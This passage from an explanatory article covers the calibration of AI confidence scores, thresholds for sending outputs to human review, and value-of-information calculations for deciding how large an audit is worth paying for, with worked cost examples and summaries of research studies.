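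The recalculated figures are approximate, because the published costs are in whole dollars and the paper has another inconsistency. An appendix gives the costs at other cost ratios with the decisions kept fixed. A higher review price should then always raise the cost, but in 11 of the 16 rows the cost is lower at a ratio of 0.64 than at 0.4. Some of the error counts behind the published costs may therefore be wrong too.

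The paper's thresholds would not suit an organisation with very different prices. At the running example's $4 per review and $80 per released error, the 148 reviews and 50 released errors for GPT-4o-mini would cost about $4,600. That is less than the $12,000 cost of never reviewing, but more than the $3,600 cost of reviewing all 900 verdicts.

### Do language models act on their own probabilities?

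Instead of using a separate rule, an organisation could tell the language model how serious different mistakes are and let it decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues tested this on code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026). They collected 360 issues from Python projects, each with one proposed patch that had passed automated tests and one that had failed. Four AI systems estimated the probability that each patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it.

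In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch was as serious an error as rejecting a good one. In the other, it was ten times as serious, and the prompt gave the matching threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. The patch and the evidence were the same in both versions, so only the decision should have changed. But the stated probability also changed, by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the system.

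Some of this was ordinary variation between answers. In a smaller test with repeated prompts, changing the costs moved the probabilities of three systems by about four to seven points more than repeating the same prompt. For the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference was too small to be sure of. Three of the systems gave lower failure probabilities on average when failures cost more, which made them more likely to accept a bad patch. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the printed threshold as its estimate 37 times.

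The next table shows the average loss per issue at the ten-to-one costs. Rejecting both patches would cost 1.

| System | Model decides | Rule applied in code to the same probabilities | Rule applied in code to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
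| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

All four systems did worse than rejecting every patch. Applying the rule in code to the same probabilities helped only a little, so most of the loss came from the probabilities. Acting on recalibrated probabilities can't produce a higher average loss than the best blanket policy, which has a loss of 1 here. GPT-5.5's loss in the third column is 3.53, so at least 2.53 of it is calibration regret. Yet GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate estimates of the four, by Brier score, when the prompt asked only for the risk and didn't mention costs.

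Using the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt prevented most of the damage, but the systems still weren't useful at these costs. The rule then accepted at most 2.25% of patches, so the loss was close to that of rejecting everything. Kudum and colleagues also asked the systems only for the risk, combined the answer with a score from another AI model, and applied the costs in code. With equal costs, this method accepted 58% to 68% of patches and reduced the loss to between 0.69 and 0.85, but at ten to one it accepted none. The study was designed so that half of the patches were bad, so an organisation with a lower failure rate might be able to accept some.

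*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and abstaining scored zero. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, equivalent to the 9.1% threshold in the code-review study. But the ten models in the study hardly abstained more often as the penalty rose. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

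The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the correct threshold to the confidence each model stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by one plus the penalty to make them comparable. GPT-5-mini improved from −0.537 to −0.087 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. No model reached zero, the score for never answering, because all of them were overconfident. GPT-5-mini's ECE on these questions was 0.58. Recalibrating the confidences should have removed most of the remaining loss, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

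A rule in code can also slightly lower a model's score if the model is underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the rule lowered GPT-5-nano's average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425. The model got nearly all the problems right, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%, so the rule withheld many correct answers.

There is also evidence that models do use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told four models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a given threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Raising its confidence this way made it abstain less, and lowering it made it abstain more.

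However, a model can use its confidence and still apply a threshold incorrectly. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in that study when the threshold was only 10%. The questions had four options, so a pure guess would have been right 25% of the time, which is above the threshold.

Moon's own experiments show that an abstention rate can be misleading. Small open models abstained on an average of 20% of questions when the prompt gave a confidence threshold of 75%, and on 91% when it also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The rate depended on this wording rather than on the threshold, since raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the added line in place made the models abstain slightly less, by 0.8 percentage points.

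Moon also recalibrated the models' estimates of whether their answers were right and applied the threshold in code. At a 50% threshold, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt when the recalibration used the same questions as the test. When the recalibration used a different set of trivia questions, the method did worse than the prompt at a 75% threshold. An organisation that applies its rule in code therefore still needs checked examples from its own work.

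The rule's results also depend on which probability it uses. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, and later asked whether they wanted to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision better than whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, confidence ratings in words had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for detecting right answers, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities the models assigned to their answer options. Where a supplier provides such probabilities, they are probably a better basis for deferral than asking the model how sure it is.

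Newer models can still be badly calibrated. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on passages from US court opinions, asking which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) each passage cited. In 31% of the items, the right holding was missing and the correct response was "none". In a pilot on 1,000 items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no right one, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%.

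Two decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items. But a stricter threshold made up for much of GPT-6 Luna's overconfidence. When Demir treated answers with a stated confidence below 90% as abstentions, the share of wrong picks fell to about the same level as when a decision model checked the answers.

Demir also measured the effect of adding a second model. On its own, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of items and sent 3.0% to a person even though the right holding was there. Accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed cut wrong citations to 9.4% but raised these unnecessary reviews to 12.7%.

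The check reduced wrong citations by 9.0 percentage points and increased unnecessary reviews by 9.7 points, so it saves money if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a review. This calculation leaves out reviews that stop a wrong citation when no right holding is available. Including them could add up to 9.0 points of reviews and raise the break-even ratio to at most 2.1. At the running example's prices, where a fault costs 20 times as much as a review, the check would save at least $645 per 100 items. A stricter policy might save more. When Demir weighted a wrong citation ten times as heavily as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

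Newer models have superseded most of the language models in these studies, including the versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2 in the moderation study, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash in the study of penalties, and GPT-5.5 in the code-review study. Their error rates and ECEs are no guide to a current system, but the threshold rule and the regret formula still apply once an organisation has measured its own system's figures. Different figures can change the result a great deal. If a new AI system halved every fault rate in the running example, band B would be 5% faulty, exactly at the threshold. Recalibrating a score that places band B below the threshold would then save nothing, whereas before it saved $12,000 a batch.

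## Deciding whether to pay for an improvement

Recalibrating the understating model saves $12,000 a batch in the running example, but calculating that saving requires knowing that 10% of band B is faulty. The organisation sees only the stated 4% and releases the band. To learn whether 4% is right, it has to pay reviewers to check a sample, which may confirm the figure.

Value-of-information analysis estimates in advance what such a check is worth. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in a 1961 textbook on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three measures from the early literature: the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility, and the highest price worth paying. The three measures give the same result for an organisation that minimises its average cost, like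 the one in the example.

The expected value of perfect information is the average saving from learning the truth before choosing:

value of perfect information = (expected cost of the best choice now) − (expected cost if the choice can wait for the truth)

The expected value of sample information is how much an organisation can expect to gain by seeing the result of a study, such as an audit of 200 outputs, before it decides. It is never negative, because the organisation can ignore the result, and it never exceeds the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding.

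### What the truth about band B is worth

Suppose the managers have seen other scores go wrong, so they think there is a 10% chance that band B's fault rate is 10% and a 90% chance that it is 4%. Their expected rate is 4.6%, just below the 5% threshold, so releasing the band is the better choice for now. Releasing it costs 3,000 × 0.046 × $80 = $11,040 on average, compared with $12,000 for reviewing every output.

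If the managers could learn the true rate first, they would release the band if the rate were 4%, at a cost of $9,600, and review it if the rate were 10%, at a cost of $12,000. The average cost would be 0.9 × $9,600 + 0.1 × $12,000 = $9,840, so perfect information is worth $1,200 a batch. This equals the 10% chance that the band is as bad as they fear, multiplied by the $12,000 that recalibration saves in that case.

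Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits this standard type of problem to Schlaifer, Raiffa and Pratt. One action has a fixed payoff, and the other's payoff depends linearly on an unknown quantity. Bickel cites proofs that, under certain conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the two actions. The managers would be indifferent if they gave the 10% rate a one-in-six chance, and perfect information would then be worth $2,000. If they thought the two rates equally likely, they would already be reviewing the band, and perfect information would again be worth $1,200.

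A study that costs less than the value of perfect information can still cost more than it is worth. In Bickel's example, an oil company can drill a well worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Knowing the well's true value before drilling would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value costs $2 million, but Bickel's formula values it at about $0.83 million for a company that cares only about average profit.

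### An audit of 200 outputs

An audit of 200 outputs from band B costs $800. If the outputs have already gone out, the audit can only improve decisions about the next batch.

The managers should start reviewing the band if they find 14 or more faults among the 200 outputs. Reviewing saves $12,000 if the band's fault rate is 10% and wastes $2,400 if it is 4%, so it is worth paying for when the chance of the 10% rate exceeds one in six. By Bayes' rule, that chance would be 8.7% after 13 faults and 20.2% after 14.

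The cutoff of fourteen faults in 200, or 7%, is higher than the 5% threshold because the managers started out fairly sure that the rate was 4%. A band with a 4% rate would still produce ten or more faults (at least 5%) in such a sample 28% of the time.

The binomial distribution gives the exact value of the audit:

- If the rate is 10%, the audit finds at least 14 faults with a probability of 0.943. This contributes 0.1 × 0.943 × $12,000 = $1,132.
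- If the rate is 4%, it finds at least 14 with a probability of 0.031, and the organisation starts reviewing by mistake. This costs 0.9 × 0.031 × $2,400 = $67.

The audit is worth $1,065, or 89% of the value of perfect information. After paying for it, the organisation gains $265 on average.

With 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000, band B contains 30,000 outputs and perfect information is worth $12,000. The same audit still costs $800 but is now worth $10,647, so the net gain is $9,847, which is 37 times the net gain with 10,000 outputs. The next table gives the results for other sample sizes.

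| Outputs audited | Start reviewing at | Cost | Value for 10,000 outputs | Net gain for 10,000 | Net gain for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 faults | $200 | $599 | $399 | $5,791 |
| 100 | 8 faults | $400 | $850 | $450 | $8,101 |
| 200 | 14 faults | $800 | $1,065 | $265 | $9,847 |
| 400 | 27 faults | $1,600 | $1,175 | −$425 | $10,153 |

For a single batch, 100 outputs would have been better than 200, but for ten batches, 400 is the best of the four sizes.

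The result also depends on how likely the managers think the 10% rate is. If they gave it less than a 6.7% chance, even perfect information about one batch would be worth less than $800. Over ten batches, a 0.67% chance would be enough to make that information worth $800, so a large organisation should check a score that a small one can reasonably trust.

Auditing 200 outputs before they go out costs $800, but reviewers would stop about nine faults, which would save $736 and reduce the net cost to $64. Savings would also offset most of the audit's cost for any other group near the threshold.

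### Labels that never arrive

Every review also records whether the output was faulty, so the organisation gets labels for reviewed outputs at no extra cost. It gets none for outputs it releases without review. Daily work therefore corrects calibration errors among reviewed outputs but leaves errors among unreviewed outputs hidden.

Suppose a review costs $3 and the organisation uses the overstating model, which sends band A to reviewers unnecessarily. After one batch, anyone who checked the records would find 120 faults in 6,000 reviews, see that the band's rate is 2% rather than the stated 4%, and stop reviewing it. If the organisation used the understating model instead, which is overconfident about band B, the 300 faults released there would leave no record unless customers complained. The organisation could lose $12,000 a batch for years without seeing a problem in its review records.

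Auditing a random sample of released outputs can be slow. With the understating model, the organisation releases 9,000 outputs a batch, and checking 1% of them would cost $360. Only 30 of those 90 audits would fall in band B, so collecting 200 from that band would take nearly seven batches. Taking most of the sample from band B would be faster, but band A still needs a few audits, because an error there would otherwise stay hidden too. The selection within each band has to be random, because auditors who pick outputs that look suspicious will overestimate the band's fault rate.

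Auditors also miss faults. If they catch 60% of them, they will find about 12 faults, or 6%, in a sample of 200 from a band with a 10% fault rate. When the auditors are the ordinary reviewers, the organisation can compare this 6% with the 5% cost ratio, because reviews prevent losses only from the faults that reviewers catch. This is equivalent to comparing the true 10% with α/d, which is 8.3%. Comparing the observed 6% with 8.3% would count the reviewers' mistakes twice, and the organisation would wrongly release the band.

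### How long a recalibration lasts

A recalibration is a set of fault rates measured on past outputs. It stays valid only while new outputs resemble the old ones.

An update to the AI system or its monitor can immediately end the benefit of a calibration improvement. Before the update, a stated 4% may have corresponded to an actual rate of 10%. Afterwards, the model may assign 4% to quite different outputs, and the actual rate for those is unknown until reviewers have checked some of them.

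Changes in the inputs can do the same damage even if the model stays the same. Suppose band B is the earlier mixture, in which half the requests have a fault rate of 3% and half have 17%. If customers send more of the safer requests, so that they make up six sevenths of the band, the band's fault rate falls from 10% to 5%. The recalibrated 10% is then wrong, even though the fault rate for each kind of request hasn't changed. A score that separated the two kinds would have stayed calibrated, which is a further benefit of resolution.

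A change in the price of a review or the cost of a fault is easier to handle, because the measured fault rates remain correct and the organisation only has to move its threshold.

An audit is worth more the longer its recalibration stays valid. The $800 audit is worth $1,065 per 10,000 outputs, so its recalibration must stay valid for about 7,500 outputs to pay for the audit. If the supplier updates the model every 5,000 outputs, the audit is worth only $532. An audit of 50 outputs would be worth about $300 over the same period and would cost $200, so small, repeated audits are a better choice when the model changes often.

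Some warning signs cost nothing. Without any labels, the organisation can see whether the share of outputs in each band has changed. It also regularly gets labels from band C, and if the fault rate there rose from 40% to 55%, the rate in band B would be worth rechecking. Steady figures are weaker evidence that band B hasn't changed, because it can get worse while band C stays the same.

### When a little information is worth nothing

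In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If information is useful at all, its value must then show increasing returns over some range, so it makes sense to buy a substantial amount or none. Managers with a small budget who buy a little information first to see whether it helps may therefore find little or no benefit, even when a larger amount would be useful.

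*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why a little information can be worthless. With a limited number of actions, each action is best for a range of beliefs, so information that moves a belief only slightly within its range can't change the action. The managers in the example release band B as long as they see less than a one-in-six chance that the rate is 10%. They now put that chance at 10%, so a vague report that could only move it to 8% or 12% would be worthless.

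*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001 working paper, published in a journal in 2002) states the conditions of the original Radner-Stiglitz theorem. There must be finitely many possible truths and signals. As information increases from zero, the probabilities of the signals must change smoothly and the best action must change continuously. There must also be only one best action when the signals carry no information.

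Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many possible truths and signals, and give examples of how it fails when a condition doesn't hold. Somebody who is indifferent between two actions gains from even a weak signal. So does somebody with a small chance of learning the whole truth, because learning it changes their belief completely. A 1% chance of learning band B's exact fault rate would be worth $12 to the managers, 1% of the value of perfect information.

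Chade and Schlee conclude that the marginal value of information starts at zero only under severe restrictions on the available information, but they think increasing returns of some kind are hard to rule out in general. Measuring information by the number of independent observations, as in an audit, often avoids the zero starting value. Even then, they construct a case in which each additional observation is worth more than the one before. A later paper, *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, gives a condition that depends only on the information and not on the user's preferences.

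Both patterns can occur in audits of band B. Auditing one output costs $4. For managers who start at 10%, it is worth about $34, because one fault would raise their belief to 22% and change the decision. Managers who start at 5% would reach only 12% after one fault, so auditing one output is worth nothing to them. Auditing ten is worth $28 to them and costs $40, but auditing 20 is worth $94 and costs $80. If these managers judged auditing by a trial of ten outputs, they would give up too early.

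Whitmeyer shows that if the buyer can choose the most useful information of any given amount, its value shows no increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. If the information is instead the least useful of its amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless. Real audits fall somewhere between these extremes, but the first result supports spending a small budget on the one band where the decision is in doubt.

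### Validating medical risk models

Before using a risk model on a new group of patients, doctors have to decide whether to test it further. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They assumed that doctors had data on only 500 American patients and would treat more aggressively if the risk was above 2%. In this sample, the model's net benefit was 0.0692, slightly higher than the 0.0672 from treating everyone.

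To find out how much the small sample mattered, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples of patients from the original 500. In 24% of them, treating everyone was better than using the model. They averaged the gain from switching to treating everyone across all 10,000 samples, counting zero for the other 76%. The average was 0.0005 per patient, equivalent to correctly identifying 400 more high-risk patients a year across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States.

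An organisation can apply the same procedure to its own audited outputs, and it won't have to make up a probability like the managers' 10% chance. It can draw many new samples from those outputs, find the cheapest policy in each sample, and average the savings compared with the policy it would otherwise choose.

A follow-up paper, *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024), estimates what a further study of a given size would be worth. A study of 1,000 patients would gain the equivalent of 806 correctly identified patients a year, out of a possible 1,004. Studying more than about 4,000 patients would add little. At treatment thresholds of 5% and 10%, the value of perfect information was zero, so no study of any size could have improved the decision.

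The maximum of 1,004 is much higher than the 400 in the earlier paper, although both start from 500 patients in the same trial. This is probably because the later calculation adds a mild initial assumption about the model's accuracy. That assumption shrinks the model's advantage over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002, and information is worth most when two options are nearly equal. Since such a small change more than doubles the estimate, it is good enough for deciding whether a study is worth considering, but not for setting the study's budget.

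Both papers also deal only with the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. If the patients in the study differ from those the doctors will treat, a larger study of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Missing quality information in model allocation

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, put a monetary value on missing information about language models. They consider a company that has to assign one model to each type of work, such as coding or answering support tickets, within a fixed budget. The company knows the prices and the volume of work but not how well each model does each job. Its records are misleading because a cheap model may look good after receiving easier requests, and because the recorded score may not measure what the company cares about.

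The researchers tested this on a benchmark that records every model's result on every prompt, so they knew the best assignment. Average quality was 0.480 with the company's raw records, 0.492 after correcting for which requests each model had received, and 0.526 with the true quality known. Each assignment was the best possible for the information used, so a better optimisation method would not have raised quality. Part of the gain came from higher spending, which rose from $3,109 to $4,386 per million requests. Because of the poor records, the company had left some of its budget unspent when it could have used it on models that were worth their price.

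On 150 paid software tasks, choosing models by their measured quality earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model for every task. Knowing in advance which model would succeed at each task would have earned a further $35,000. This is an upper limit, like the value of perfect information, because no evaluation could predict every result.

Re-running a random sample of requests on each model corrects the first bias in the records but not the second. In data from a video service, Khosravi and Huo treated clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome that mattered. Completely removing the first bias made decisions slightly worse than using the raw records, because the two biases had partly cancelled out. So auditing a larger sample of AI outputs can't make up for auditors who consistently overlook one kind of fault.

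The paper also offers a test of whether more evidence is needed. The company finds the best assignment under its current estimates, then lowers the chosen models' scores and raises all the other models' scores as far as the evidence allows. If the same assignment is still the best, no further measurement can improve it. With errors as large as those in the video data, only one of 210 assignments passed this test.

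The same test works for the bands. With a threshold of 5%, bands A and C don't need an audit if their fault rates are certainly between 1% and 3% and between 25% and 60%, respectively. Band B needs one because its rate could be 4% or 10%.

### The order of work

Some of these checks need only arithmetic, so it makes sense to do them before paying for an audit.

1. **Estimate the review cost C, the loss L and the share d of faults that reviewers catch.** Rough figures are enough at first. The threshold is α/d, and if the decision for every band is the same across the plausible range, better figures aren't worth paying for.
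2. **Check whether review capacity is the limit.** If reviewers are always busy with outputs worth checking, recalibration alone changes what they check only if faults differ in cost or several models share a queue.
3. **Multiply L by the ECE.** This gives the most that recalibration could save per output. If the total is less than the cost of the work, stop here. The ECE has to include released outputs, since one calculated from review records alone would leave out the hidden errors.
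4. **Count the outputs whose true fault rate could lie on the other side of the threshold.** For each band, multiply the number of outputs by L, by the possible distance past the threshold, and by the chance of such an error. If the managers gave band A a 2% chance of having an 8% fault rate, the result would be 6,000 × $80 × 0.03 × 0.02 = $288 a batch, compared with $1,200 for band B.
5. **Audit a random sample from the bands where that figure is largest.** Decide beforehand how many faults would change the policy, and choose the sample size by how many outputs the organisation expects to process before the next change to the model or its inputs.
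6. **Recalibrate, then compare the remaining options.** These are a score with better resolution, more reviewers, and an AI system that makes fewer faults.

The comparison in the last step should start from the cost after recalibration. Suppose the organisation uses the understating model and spends $37,600 a batch. A new AI system that halved every fault rate would reduce this to $20,800, an apparent saving of $16,800. But recalibrating the old system would reduce the cost to $25,600, so the new one would save only $4,800 more. The signal that splits band B into groups with fault rates of 3% and 17% would save $2,400 after recalibration, and could be the better choice if it costs much less than the new system.

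Savings from different improvements don't simply add up. Suppose the organisation can check only 1,000 outputs a batch and follows the understating model's probabilities. Neither recalibrating the model nor hiring more reviewers saves anything alone, because recalibration leaves nobody to review band B and hiring leaves band B marked for release. An organisation that tested each improvement separately would therefore reject both, even though making them together saves $12,000 a batch after the cost of the extra reviews.

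When two options cost about the same, the one that still works when prices change is preferable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that methods applied after training don't require retraining the model when costs change. An organisation that built the old prices into the model's training would have to train it again if the price of a review rose from $4 to $6.
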